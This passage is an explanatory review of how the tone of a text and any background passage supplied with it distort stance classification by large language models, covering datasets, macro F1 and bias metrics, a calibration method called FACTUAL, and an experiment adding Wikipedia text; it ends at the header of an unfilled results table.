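# How the sentiment and stance of a supplied passage distort stance classification by language models

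## Stance, sentiment and the passage supplied as background

Stance detection is the task of deciding whether a text's author supports something, opposes it, or takes no visible position. Political scientists and public health researchers use it to gauge opinion across collections of posts too large to read by hand. Many now use a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-predicting system behind chatbots, to assign the labels. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), for example, applies open-source LLMs to Reddit discussions of data center construction.

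A post often makes sense only to someone who already knows the subject. Some researchers therefore add background text to the prompt, typically an encyclopedia entry on the person or policy in question. Nguyen and Kim (2025) found in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* that the model's answer then tends to move toward the attitude of the background text and away from what the post says, and that accuracy mostly falls. "Attitude" here can mean either stance or sentiment, and both the post and the background text can have either.

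*Stance* is whether a text is for, against or neutral toward a *target*, which can be a person, policy or proposition. *Sentiment* is the positive, negative or neutral tone of a text, whatever the text is about. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) describes stance as how a person would answer a proposition, and sentiment as emotional valence. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026), a review of how computational linguists use such terms, notes that, unlike sentiment, stance always needs a target.

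Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, gives the example of a tweet from the 2012 US presidential campaign: "Romney will be a terrible president." The tweet is negative in tone and plainly hostile to Mitt Romney, but if the target is his opponent, Barack Obama, the right label is "in favor". This inference is only probable, since a voter can dislike both candidates, but the task asks for the most likely reading. Burnham gives the reverse case, "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which has a happy tone but a hostile stance toward Trump. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" has a clear stance but hardly any tone, and could come from an enthusiastic or a reluctant voter.

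The label also depends on how the researcher words the target. A tweet labeled as in favor of "legalization of abortion" would be labeled as against the "pro-life movement". So a classifier has to find an attitude and then decide whether it is directed at the given target. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) identifies this second step as the difference between stance detection and sentiment classification. The classifier labels the position a message conveys. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, distinguish that public position from the author's private attitude, which may differ.

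Mismatches between stance and sentiment are not rare. For *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) had people label the same tweets twice. Annotators first judged each tweet's stance toward a given target. A few months later, annotators saw only the tweet and judged whether its language was positive or negative. According to *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020), 60% of the tweets for the target "atheism" in that data are positive in tone while 63% oppose atheism, presumably because many of them praise God. For "climate change is a real concern", half the tweets are negative and 59% agree with the proposition.

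Pandemic tweets lean even further toward the negative. In *Stance Detection in COVID-19 Tweets*, Glandt, Khanal and colleagues (2021) found negative language in 88% of the tweets that opposed a target such as mask wearing and in 62% of those that supported one. Supporters were often angry at people who refused to comply. Tone is therefore a poor clue to stance, since these percentages imply that about two in five of the negative tweets that took a side were supportive.

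### Four quantities

The *classified text* is the text the model has to label, and the *supplied passage* is any other text the researcher adds to the prompt as background. Each has its own stance and sentiment, but only the stance of the classified text is the correct label.

All four can vary independently. The invented tweets and encyclopedia entries below share the target "keeping schools closed" during a pandemic.

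| | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet against closures | "Back in class on Monday! My daughter is dancing round the kitchen." | "Five months of shut schools. My son has stopped asking about his friends." |
| Tweet for closures | "So proud of our district for staying remote. Everyone safe, everyone learning!" | "Reopen in September and we'll be burying teachers by Christmas." |
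| Entry against closures | "Pupils thrived on their return, and reopened schools gave whole towns a lift." | "Closures cut millions of children off from lessons and meals, for little benefit." |
| Entry for closures | "Closures protected grandparents and teachers, and families took happily to remote lessons." | "Teachers died where schools stayed open, and officials who delayed closures made the toll worse." |

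The correct label for the cheerful tweet against closures is "against". A model that mistakes the tweet's cheer for support will answer "for", even without a passage. If the gloomy entry against closures is supplied with the tweet, a model that copies the entry's stance will answer "against", and so will a model that treats the entry's gloom as opposition. Both get the label right by accident, and nobody could tell from the answer which mistake the model made.

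Pairing the gloomy tweet against closures with the gloomy entry in favor of them does separate the effects of the entry's stance and tone. The tweet's stance, the tweet's tone and the entry's tone all lead to "against", and only the entry's stance leads to "for". If the model answers "against" without the entry and "for" with it, the likely cause is its tendency to adopt the entry's stance.

Real encyclopedia entries seldom argue this openly. An entry on pandemic school closures may take no side but mostly describe deaths, lost lessons and missed meals, so its stance is neutral and its sentiment is negative. To find out which of the two affected a model's classification, a researcher has to measure them separately. Nguyen and Kim did this by asking the model under test for the passage's stance toward the target and for its sentiment, in separate prompts that left out the tweet. Their figures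 therefore record the stance and sentiment that the model assigned to each passage, and another model might assign different ones.

### Datasets and scores

Four collections of labelled texts recur in this research.

| Dataset | Texts | Targets | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 Task 6 | 4,163 tweets | Atheism, climate change is a real concern, feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, legalization of abortion | Favor, against, neither |
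| P-Stance | 21,574 tweets | Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders | Favor, against |
| COVID-19-Stance | 6,133 tweets | Anthony Fauci, keeping schools closed, stay-at-home orders, wearing a face mask | Favor, against, neither |
| VAST | 23,525 pairs of a reader comment and a topic | 5,634 topics | Pro, con, neutral |

The first dataset is from Mohammad and colleagues, who labelled each tweet for both stance and sentiment. It was used in a 2016 competition and is still in use. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tests language models on the same five targets. Glandt and colleagues based COVID-19-Stance on the same annotation method. Both teams found tweets through partisan hashtags, then deleted the hashtags at the end of each tweet so that they would not reveal the stance label.

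The third label means different things in different datasets. In the 2016 data, annotators found positive evidence of neutrality in fewer than 1% of tweets, so "neither" nearly always means that the tweet gives no clue to its stance. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (Allaway and McKeown, 2020) introduced VAST (Varied Stance Topics), which uses comments from a *New York Times* debate section. Annotators marked only 350 examples as neutral, so Allaway and McKeown created more by pairing comments with randomly drawn, unrelated topics. VAST also shows how much a label can depend on the target. One comment, about tipping in restaurants, is labelled "pro" for the topic "living wage" and "con" for "restaurant owners".

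The P-Stance dataset has only two labels, "favor" and "against". Li, Sosea and colleagues (2021), in *P-Stance*, also collected a third but dropped it because annotators could not agree on when to use it. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, then rose from 0.60 to 0.81. A model tested on P-Stance therefore has to choose a side every time. In Nguyen and Kim's measurements on this dataset, the passages also had to be labeled as favorable or opposed, even if the passage was a perfectly neutral entry on Joe Biden.

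Researchers usually report results as *macro F1*. For each label they compute precision $P$, the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, and recall $R$, the share of the texts truly carrying the label that the model finds. F1 combines the two, and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose ten tweets about school closures include five against, three in favor and two that are neither. A model labels all five opposing tweets correctly, but also labels two of the supportive tweets and one of the "neither" tweets "against". It labels the other two correctly.

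- "Against": 5 of 8 uses are right and the model finds 5 of 5, so $P = 0.625$, $R = 1$ and $F_1 = 0.77$.
- "Favor": 1 of 1 use is right and the model finds 1 of 3, so $P = 1$, $R = 0.33$ and $F_1 = 0.50$.
- "Neither": 1 of 1 use is right and the model finds 1 of 2, so $P = 1$, $R = 0.5$ and $F_1 = 0.67$.

Macro F1 is the average of the three F1 scores, 0.65. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 0.70. The gap widens as a model overuses one label. If it answered "against" every time, accuracy would be 0.50 and macro F1 would be 0.22. Macro F1 is therefore sensitive to anything that pushes a model's answers toward one label. Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Mohammad and colleagues average only the F1 scores for "favor" and "against", which would give 0.63 in this example.

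Mohammad and colleagues tested how well sentiment alone could predict stance. They imagined a system that knows the true sentiment of every tweet and converts it into a stance, choosing for each target whichever conversion works better (positive means "favor", or positive means "against"). Averaged over the five targets, it scored 53.1 out of 100, compared with 40.1 for always guessing the most common label and 58.0 for a simple classifier trained on short sequences of words and letters. Results varied widely by target. The sentiment system did as well as the trained classifier on atheism, but on climate change it scored 34.3, below the 42.1 for always guessing the most common label.

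### The case for adding Wikipedia text

Short posts often omit a lot of context. About 28% of the Hillary Clinton tweets in the 2016 data mention neither "Hillary" nor "Clinton", and 67% of the abortion tweets contain none of the terms "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice". One user says they plan to vote for "Monica Lewinsky's Ex-boyfriends Wife". Neither a person nor a program could label that tweet without knowing the relevant facts about the Clintons.

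Burnham includes this dependence in the definition of the task, under which a text expresses a stance if a human who reads it with the relevant context would infer that stance. Burnham's example is two tweets cheering for Univision, a Spanish-language broadcaster that had fallen out with Donald Trump. Annotators labelled one tweet as against Trump and the other as neutral, and Burnham's explanation is that those who chose neutral did not know about the quarrel. In a separate set of texts about Trump, human coders disagreed on 19.5% of those that named him and 34.0% of those that did not.

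The definition leaves room for a classifier to use outside information, and it also limits the use. Context may change what a reader takes the text to express, but the stance remains that of the text. Knowing about the quarrel turns praise of Univision into evidence about Trump. Knowing that an encyclopedia entry is critical of Trump tells a reader nothing about what this particular author thinks. (When context counts as legitimate evidence is a harder question than this pair of cases suggests.)

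In 2022 the evidence seemed to favor giving models such information. He, Mokhberian and Lerman (2022), in *Infusing Knowledge from Wikipedia to Enhance Stance Detection*, worked with BERT, an earlier and smaller kind of language model that turns a text into a list of numbers for a classifier to use. They *fine-tuned* it, which means that they continued its training on labelled stance examples and so adjusted its internal weights to the task. Their system, WS-BERT, received the Wikipedia summary of the target along with the text. It beat the same kind of model without Wikipedia in every comparison, measured in macro F1 out of 100:

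| Test | Without Wikipedia | With Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| P-Stance, same target in training and test | 82.1 | 82.8 |
| COVID-19-Stance, same target in training and test | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| P-Stance, trained on one politician and tested on another | 62.5 | 68.3 |
| VAST, all topics | 70.0 | 74.5 |

The gains are small for targets with plenty of training examples and larger for those with few or none. He et al. took this as a sign that the passage was filling gaps in the model's knowledge. The survey *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024) describes WS-BERT as a significant improvement, along with TarBK-BERT, which came out the same year as WS-BERT and also draws on Wikipedia.

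The design of WS-BERT complicates that reading for the first three rows. For tweets, He and colleagues used one BERT-type model to encode the tweet and target and a second to encode the Wikipedia text. They then joined the two lists of numbers and fed them to a single layer that computes a *logit* for each label, a raw score that a final step converts into a probability. In symbols, with $h(d,t)$ for the encoded tweet and target and $h(w)$ for the encoded passage, the logits are

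$$z = W_1\,h(d,t) + W_2\,h(w) + b$$

The passage affects the scores only through the middle term, which does not depend on the tweet. Every tweet about a given target comes with the same passage, so the passage adds one fixed amount to the "favor" score and another to the "against" score for all of them. This can tilt the answers for a whole target toward one label, but it cannot help the model interpret a reference in a tweet, such as "Monica Lewinsky's ex-boyfriend's wife". When training and test share a single target, the constant $b$ could have the same effect, so the gains of 0.7 and 1.4 points must come from something else, such as differences in how training went.

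The VAST result is better evidence. For VAST, He and colleagues fed the comment, topic and passage to one model as a single sequence, so the passage could affect how the model processed the comment. The topics included "b-12" (the vitamin) and "2big2fail", where a short explanation plausibly helps. The passages came from an automatic search and were sometimes irrelevant, but He and colleagues suggest that training on such noisy material taught the model to handle it. They also warned that Wikipedia pages may contain opinions about their subjects, and that keeping those opinions from affecting the model remained an open problem.

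### From fine-tuned classifiers to prompts

WS-BERT was trained on many labelled examples that paired a text with a passage, so it could learn how much to rely on the passage. A prompted language model has usually had no such training. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) surveys the ways of using language models for this task. *Zero-shot* prompting describes the task without worked examples, while *few-shot* prompting includes some. Neither changes the model's weights. *Chain-of-thought* prompting asks the model to reason in writing before it answers, often with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step." Larger models can also be fine-tuned, but this takes more computation. In older work, such as Allaway and McKeown's, "zero-shot" means that the test topics did not occur in training, even if the model had seen many examples on other topics.

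Nguyen and Kim's basic prompt is zero-shot. It gives the tweet, asks for its stance toward the target, and introduces the passage with the words "The following information can be helpful". It then lists the permitted labels and asks for a one-word answer. The prompt thus encourages the model to use the passage, which it places between the tweet and the answer.

The model processes all of this as one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model maintains a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, to which each layer adds its results. Some of those results come from *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, giving some earlier tokens more weight than others. At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into a logit for every token in its vocabulary, including those that begin the words "favor"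 and "against". WS-BERT kept tweets and Wikipedia text in separate encoders until the final layer, but in a prompt they share one sequence, so the attention heads can draw on either when the model produces its answer.

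## Taking the tone of a text for its stance

A language model can mistake the tone of a text for its stance even without a supplied passage of the kind Nguyen and Kim added. In one P-Stance tweet, a supporter of Donald Trump tells Democrats to "put a sock in it" and calls their attacks stupid and hollow. A language model labeled the tweet as against Trump and cited the derogatory words in its written reasoning, although they were aimed at Trump's critics. In *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give this example of what they call a *sentiment-stance spurious correlation*, a model's tendency to read positive tone as support and negative tone as opposition.

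### Measuring the habit

Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-70b-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo on SemEval-2016, P-Stance and VAST. They split each dataset into texts of positive, neutral and negative tone. SemEval already had human sentiment labels, and they used GPT-4 to label the other two. Within each group they computed the recall for each stance label, then subtracted that label's recall over the whole dataset. The models predicted support too often for positive texts and opposition too often for negative ones.

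To put a single number on this, they used the standard deviation of recall across the labels, or RStd. With $K$ labels, recall $R_i$ for label $i$ and average recall $\bar{R}$,

$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(R_i-\bar{R}\right)^2}$$

Suppose a model finds 90% of the supportive texts in a group, 60% of the opposing ones and 60% of the neutral ones. The average is 70, the deviations are 20, −10 and −10, and their squares average 200, so RStd is 14.1. A model that finds every label equally often scores zero. *Bias-SSC* is the plain average of RStd over the three tone groups $S$:

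$$\text{Bias-SSC} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{RStd}(X_s)$$

where $X_s$ is the set of texts with tone $s$. With a plain description of the task as the prompt, the two models scored as follows.

| Model and dataset | RStd, positive texts | RStd, neutral texts | RStd, negative texts | Bias-SSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SemEval | 29.4 | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.1 |
| LLaMA-2, SemEval | 22.2 | 23.7 | 7.6 | 17.8 |
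| GPT-3.5, P-Stance | 33.8 | 23.5 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| LLaMA-2, P-Stance | 33.3 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5, VAST | 36.3 | 19.8 | 30.0 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA-2, VAST | 30.2 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 16.9 |

P-Stance has only two labels, so RStd on this dataset is half the gap between their recalls. GPT-3.5's RStd of 33.8 on positive tweets therefore means a gap of about 68 percentage points. Among tweets with a positive tone, the model identified support for a politician far more reliably than opposition.

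### Telling a model to ignore tone

Li and colleagues tried warning the model in the prompt that sentiment need not match the author's attitude, and that it should "avoid directly using emotion as the only basis" for its judgment. In a separate test, they instead gave the model four worked examples, each with the correct label and a chain of reasoning that GPT-4 wrote. The table gives Bias-SSC for each prompt.

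| Model and prompt | SemEval | P-Stance | VAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain | 27.1 | 23.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-3.5, warning | 23.8 | 23.5 | 30.5 |
| GPT-3.5, worked examples | 18.1 | 22.8 | 16.3 |
| LLaMA-2, plain | 17.8 | 23.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA-2, warning | 19.2 | 24.9 | 19.6 |
| LLaMA-2, worked examples | 27.5 | 22.8 | 22.6 |

The warning lowered Bias-SSC in two of the six cases, and the only sizeable drop was GPT-3.5's on SemEval. Most of that drop came from neutral tweets, and the warning did little for the positive and negative tweets it was meant to help with. RStd fell from 25.2 to 16.3 on neutral tweets and from 26.8 to 24.4 on negative ones, but rose from 29.4 to 30.5 on positive ones.

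Worked examples raised GPT-3.5's F1 from 52.8 to 67.6 on SemEval and from 49.9 to 69.9 on VAST. LLaMA-2 got slightly worse on both, with a much higher Bias-SSC. Worked examples can teach a model more than how to treat tone, such as when to answer "neutral", so GPT-3.5's improvement doesn't show that it stopped relying on sentiment.

With the warning, LLaMA-2's F1 on SemEval rose from 60.1 to 63.6 even though its Bias-SSC got worse. Across 97 sets of results, however, Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.40 between Bias-SSC and F1, and concluded that the bias harms performance. Some correlation is to be expected whatever the cause, because a model that misses most texts of one label has both uneven recall and a low F1 for that label.

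### What else makes recall uneven

RStd measures how uneven the recalls are but not which label the model favors. If a model overuses "against" and has recalls of 90, 60 and 60 in each of the three groups, its Bias-SSC is 14.1 even though tone has no effect on its answers.

The neutral column suggests that something like this happened on SemEval. GPT-3.5's recall was nearly as uneven for neutral tweets as for the others, and LLaMA-2's was most uneven for neutral tweets. These tweets make up only about 6% of the dataset but count for a third of Bias-SSC. Their RStd is also noisy, since the whole dataset has only about 60 neutral tweets that oppose their target. The "neutral" label also covers tweets with both positive and negative language, because Mohammad and colleagues merged those with tweets that had neither.

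The evidence that the models follow tone is therefore the comparison of each label's recall across tone groups, and Bias-SSC adds little to it. A better summary number would keep that comparison. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, use one called *equal opportunity* to study dialect and reading difficulty. Applied to tone, it would be

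$$P(\text{answer favor} \mid \text{supportive, positive}) - P(\text{answer favor} \mid \text{supportive, negative})$$

This measure is zero for the hypothetical model that overuses "against" everywhere, and positive for a model that recognizes support only when the tone is cheerful. Using their version of the measure, Dubreuil and colleagues found that models wrongly associate simple writing with support for marijuana, and African American English with opposition to Trump, though the dialect effects were small. Tone is one of several surface features that can affect a model's answer.

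Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, describe another source of uneven recall. They had GPT-4o-mini rate how hard each text-target pair is to interpret, on seven scales from 0 to 4, and combined the ratings into an index. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The models answered "against" too often on easier texts and shifted to "none" on the hardest. Of the 87 opposing tweets in the hardest part of SemEval, 68 were labeled "none". Either tendency makes recall uneven in any tone group.

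One of the seven scales rates the mismatch between a text's tone and its stance. It predicted errors poorly, and the index tracked accuracy slightly better without it. Whether the text mentions the target mattered far more. Accuracy on SemEval fell from 91% when the target was fully visible to 61% when it was least visible. This suggests tone is not the main cause of mistakes. But a model that confuses tone with stance may also fail to notice when the two differ, so GPT-4o-mini's ratings could understate the problem.

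*When tone is good evidence.* Uneven recall can also result from using the available evidence well. Suppose that 80 of 100 cheerful tweets about a politician support that politician and 20 don't. In half of each group the stance is plain, and in the other half the only clue is the tone. A reader who answers "favor" for every unclear tweet gets 90 of the 100 right, which is the best possible result with this information. But recall is 100% for "favor" and 50% for "against", so RStd is 25, which looks like a serious bias.

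This defense may well apply to P-Stance, where every target is a politician. It fails for SemEval as a whole, where only 32% of the positive tweets support their target and 44% oppose it. A model that reads positive tone as support across SemEval's five targets is relying on a rule that the data contradict, although the rule may still hold within a single target.

Li and colleagues checked whether the mix of labels affected their measure. They drew a sample of SemEval tweets with equal numbers of each stance in each tone group and got a Bias-SSC of 27.3, almost the same as before. This was to be expected, because recall is already computed separately for each label. The check accounts for unequal counts but not for the possibility that some groups contain harder tweets.

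A positive text that opposes its target can be hard for anyone to classify, because it often praises something else instead of mentioning the target. Mohammad and colleagues give the example of a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican field, where the target is Trump. As with the Romney tweet, the reader has to infer a view of one rival from an opinion about the other. About 27% of the SemEval tweets that oppose their target express an opinion about something else, compared with 5% of those that support it.

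The tone of these tweets is easy to read, but their stance on the target is hard to infer. When Mohammad and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect sentiment, it scored 75.8 on tweets with an opinion about the target and 76.2 on tweets with an opinion about something else. When they trained one to detect stance, the scores were 62.5 and 37.9. A model might therefore have low recall on positive tweets that oppose the target because it fails to infer their stance, and it might then fall back on tone. A researcher could separate the difficulty of the tweets from the model's reliance on tone by computing the recall of individual human annotators on the same groups of tweets. People would probably find some groups harder too, and only the differences in the model's recall that exceed theirs would need a special explanation.

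### How datasets reward the shortcut

A classifier that relies on tone can do fairly well, which is one reason this reliance is hard to remove. The hypothetical system that converts each SemEval tweet's true sentiment into a stance scored 61.0 on tweets that express an opinion about the target itself, close to the trained classifier's 62.5. It scored 30.0 on tweets about something else. Relying on tone usually works because 61% of the tweets express an opinion about the target.

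But sentiment adds little when a classifier can also learn the words that people use about each target. Mohammad and colleagues gave their classifier lists of positive and negative words on top of the word and letter sequences it already used. The lists raised its score for detecting sentiment from 70.2 to 76.4 but lowered its score for stance from 58.0 to 56.4.

Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) showed in *tWT–WT* how little some datasets require a classifier to consider the target. They trained two versions of a BERT model on stance labels, one with the tweet and target and one with only the tweet. On SemEval, the tweet-only version reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the version given both and 57.2% for always choosing the most common label.

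The result was starker for WT–WT, a dataset of more than 50,000 tweets about possible company mergers. The model was always tested on a merger that was not in its training data. On health-care mergers, it scored an F1 of 0.72 both with and without the target, close to the human level of about 0.74. On an entertainment merger, including the target raised the F1 from 0.35 to 0.43.

Only about 2% of the tweets in WT–WT had labels for more than one target, and none in SemEval did, so a model could learn to associate words directly with labels. For example, "block" appears in 22% of the tweets that predict a merger will fail. Sentiment was another such cue. Surprisingly, tweets that supported a merger were more negative, averaging 0.24 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), while tweets that refuted one averaged 0.66. If Kaushal and colleagues have not swapped the two figures, a classifier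 trained on this data would learn to treat negative tone as a sign of support, so the link a model learns between tone and stance can depend on the subject of its training data.

To make the shortcut useless, Kaushal and colleagues added new targets to the same tweets, so that the same words and tone came with different labels. They negated each merger, so a tweet labeled "support" for the merger was labeled "refute" for its negation. They also paired tweets with mergers the tweets did not discuss and labeled those pairs "unrelated". The F1 of the model without the target fell to 0.26, barely above random guessing, and the F1 of the model with the target fell to just over 0.5. So even the model given the target had owed much of its earlier score to cues in the tweet alone.

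These models learned from the labeled tweets. A prompted language model doesn't learn the task this way, so its tendency to confuse tone with stance must have another source. Li and colleagues attribute it to the models' training text but did not test this. Their guess is plausible because in much ordinary writing, such as product reviews, the thing praised is also the topic.

### A leaning toward the target

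A model may also give a wrong label because it associates the target itself with support or opposition. Li and colleagues call this *target preference bias* and measure it with *Bias-TPB*, the average of RStd over the targets $T$ instead of over the tone groups:

$$\text{Bias-TPB} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\text{RStd}(X_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the set of texts about target $t$. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 22.6 on SemEval and 5.4 on P-Stance, and LLaMA-2 scored 17.6 and 9.1. Telling the models to leave out their "inherent attitude" toward the target changed the SemEval figures only to 21.9 and 16.4.

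Bias-TPB has the same weaknesses as Bias-SSC. A model that overuses "against" for every target gets a high score without preferring any target to another. A model can also get a low score while classifying poorly. GPT-3.5 had its lowest RStd among the SemEval targets on atheism, at 5.8, because it was about equally bad at finding every label, and its F1 there was only 27.5.

A single error is usually not enough to identify the bias that caused it. A model would label the "put a sock in it" tweet as against Trump if it mistook tone for stance, but also if it associated Trump with opposition.

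Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, looked for political leanings more directly. They sorted stances into left-leaning and right-leaning and compared how well GPT-3.5 and seven open-source models recognized each kind. Performance differed significantly between the two kinds in all three datasets, but which kind the models recognized better depended on the dataset. For two of the three, the direction reported in the paper's text does not match its table of scores. No model differed significantly from the others, and asking a model to reason about a text's political bias first did not help. Ng and colleagues concluded that the gaps came mainly from the data being classified.

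Their SemEval comparison cannot separate a political leaning from a preference for one label. Every stance they counted as left-leaning was in favor of a target, such as the feminist movement, and every right-leaning one was against a target. A model that overuses "against" would therefore seem better at recognizing right-leaning stances. Their second set of tweets, about the 2016 election, avoids this problem because support for Trump and opposition to Hillary Clinton both count as right-leaning. The gap there is better evidence that political content matters, though it could still reflect differences in how people on each side write.

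The negated targets that Kaushal and colleagues used would help distinguish a model that follows tone from one that has its own leaning. If a researcher asks about the same cheerful text with "legalization of abortion" as the target and then with "a ban on abortion", a model that follows tone will answer "favor" both times, while a model that leans toward legalization will answer "favor" and then "against", whatever the text says. A model that reads the text correctly will also reverse its answer, but the order will depend on the author's position, so the researcher needs texts from both sides to tell it from a model with a leaning.

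### Training a second model to correct the first

Since prompts had little effect, Li and colleagues proposed a trained correction called FACTUAL (Counterfactual Augmented Calibration Network). The language model first gives a label and its reasoning, after seeing the four worked examples. A much smaller model, RoBERTa-base, then reads the text, the target, the label and the reasoning, and gives the final label. The small model is the *calibration network*. In theory it undoes a distortion. If the language model's answers follow the unbiased probabilities multiplied by a bias term, then

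$$P_{\text{unbiased}} = P_{\text{observed}} \times P_{\text{bias}}^{-1}$$

and the network learns to approximate the inverse of the bias. In practice it is a classifier trained on correct labels, with the language model's opinion as part of its input, and nothing forces it to learn only about bias.

To direct its attention, Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the training texts in two ways. One rewrite changes the wording and emotion but keeps the stance, so the correct label stays the same. The other changes as little as possible but reverses the stance. Writing $p(y\mid\cdot)$ for the probability that the network gives to the original label, $x$ for the original text, $x^{*}$ for the version with a new tone and $\tilde{x}$ for the version with the opposite stance, training minimizes the sum over all examples of

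$$-\log p(y\mid x)\;-\;\log p(y\mid x^{*})\;+\;\log p(y\mid \tilde{x})$$

The first two terms reward the network for giving the original label, and the third penalizes it for doing so, because that label is now wrong. Three human judges checked 500 rewrites and found that 91% of the tone changes and 89% of the stance reversals followed the instructions.

The table shows F1 followed by Bias-SSC. The SemEval tests use targets from the training data, and the VAST tests use new topics.

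| Version | LLaMA-2, SemEval | GPT-3.5, SemEval | LLaMA-2, VAST | GPT-3.5, VAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 68.0 / 27.5 | 73.3 / 18.1 | 67.3 / 22.6 | 70.1 / 16.3 |
| Network, no rewrites | 71.6 / 15.4 | 70.4 / 12.9 | 76.6 / 21.9 | 77.5 / 17.3 |
| Network, tone rewrites only | 69.4 / 10.7 | 71.7 / 10.2 | 77.5 / 21.7 | 77.8 / 22.3 |
| Network, stance rewrites only | 71.3 / 13.1 | 74.1 / 14.4 | 79.4 / 24.0 | 79.4 / 26.5 |
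| Full FACTUAL | 73.8 / 9.6 | 76.2 / 11.3 | 79.6 / 19.9 | 80.0 / 13.3 |

The full system had the best F1 in every column and always lowered Bias-SSC compared with the language model alone. On P-Stance, it raised F1 from about 81 to 85 for LLaMA-2 and 84 for GPT-3.5, and lowered Bias-SSC from 22.8 to 17.2 and 16.0, respectively. On SemEval, it lowered Bias-TPB from 27.6 to 5.5 for LLaMA-2 and from 13.5 to 7.7 for GPT-3.5.

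Much of this comes from ordinary training on labeled examples. On SemEval, the network without any rewrites achieved about two-thirds of LLaMA-2's reduction in Bias-SSC and three-quarters of GPT-3.5's. On VAST, RoBERTa alone scored 73.2, higher than either language model. Tone rewrites reduced Bias-SSC further on SemEval, as expected if the network had been relying on tone. The VAST results are harder to explain. For GPT-3.5, each kind of rewrite raised Bias-SSC when used alone, and only the combination lowered it. The breakdown for P-Stance is unusable because its printed figures are identical to those for SemEval.

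The VAST result for LLaMA-2 also depends on the comparison. FACTUAL's Bias-SSC of 19.9 is lower than the 22.6 with worked examples but higher than the 16.9 with the plain prompt. (Another table in the paper gives 23.9 for the plain prompt, but the RStd figures for the three tone groups average to 16.9.)

The rewrites help most clearly on unfamiliar SemEval targets. When Li and colleagues held each target out of training, the network without rewrites scored 59.8 with LLaMA-2 and 61.4 with GPT-3.5, below the language models' own scores of 65.1 and 71.5. With rewrites, it scored 69.6 and 72.5. So a correction trained only on existing labels can make answers worse when the target changes, and rewritten texts seem to prevent that. For GPT-3.5, however, the gain over the model alone is only one point, and it requires labeled data, thousands of generated texts and a second model.

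### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 are several generations old, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to current systems. Niu and Zhang found a large difference even between two models released within a few months of each other in 2024. In the band of SemEval texts where GPT-4o-mini overused "against" the most, it gave that label 81% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o answered "none" more readily on hard texts.

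A test from October 2026 suggests that reversals have become uncommon. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* counts the errors of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 on a set of conversations, with the models' extended reasoning switched off. GPT-5.6 made 655 errors, 35 of which confused "favor" with "against". Claude Sonnet 5 made 710, including 101 of this kind. The remaining errors all involved "neutral".

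If these models routinely took tone for stance, texts like the "put a sock in it" tweet would produce many reversals, so the tendency must be weaker than it was or have less effect on the final label. But the counts combine texts of every tone, and a milder form of the tendency could explain some of the errors involving "neutral". A model makes the same mistake when it labels a cheerful message with no stance "favor" or an angry supporter's message "neutral".

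## What happens when a passage about the target is added

A model given a passage about the target can confuse that passage with the tweet. Background of this kind had helped WS-BERT, but when Nguyen and Kim tested it with prompted language models, it mostly made the models' answers worse.

### The experiment

The eight models were Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic, GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, two Llama models from Meta and four Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. The number at the end of each Llama or Qwen name is the model's size in billions of *parameters*, the weights that training adjusts. Nguyen and Kim also trained WS-BERT for comparison.

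They used the test tweets of three datasets: 800 from COVID-19-Stance, 2,157 from P-Stance and 1,249 from SemEval-2016. These tweets cover 12 targets. Each target had one passage of each of the following kinds, which accompanied every tweet about that target:

- a Wikipedia excerpt, taken for the first two datasets from the collection that He and colleagues had made for WS-BERT
- a summary of the target that GPT-4o mini produced with a web search
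- a version of the Wikipedia excerpt that GPT-4o mini rewrote to oppose the target
- a version that GPT-4o mini rewrote to favor the target

GPT-4o mini wrote the rewrites under an instruction to "be discreet" and to leave the factual content unchanged. The rewritten passages therefore imitate a slanted source, while the web summaries may have whatever slant the search results had.

All the language models received the basic zero-shot prompt, with the passage between the question about the tweet and the permitted labels. To get a score without a passage, Nguyen and Kim removed only the sentence containing the passage. They set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero and ran each test once.

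### Accuracy with and without the passage

The table shows results for unmodified Wikipedia text. Each cell gives the accuracy without a passage, followed in parentheses by the percentage-point changes in accuracy and macro F1 when the model received the passage.

| Model | COVID-19-Stance | P-Stance | SemEval-2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
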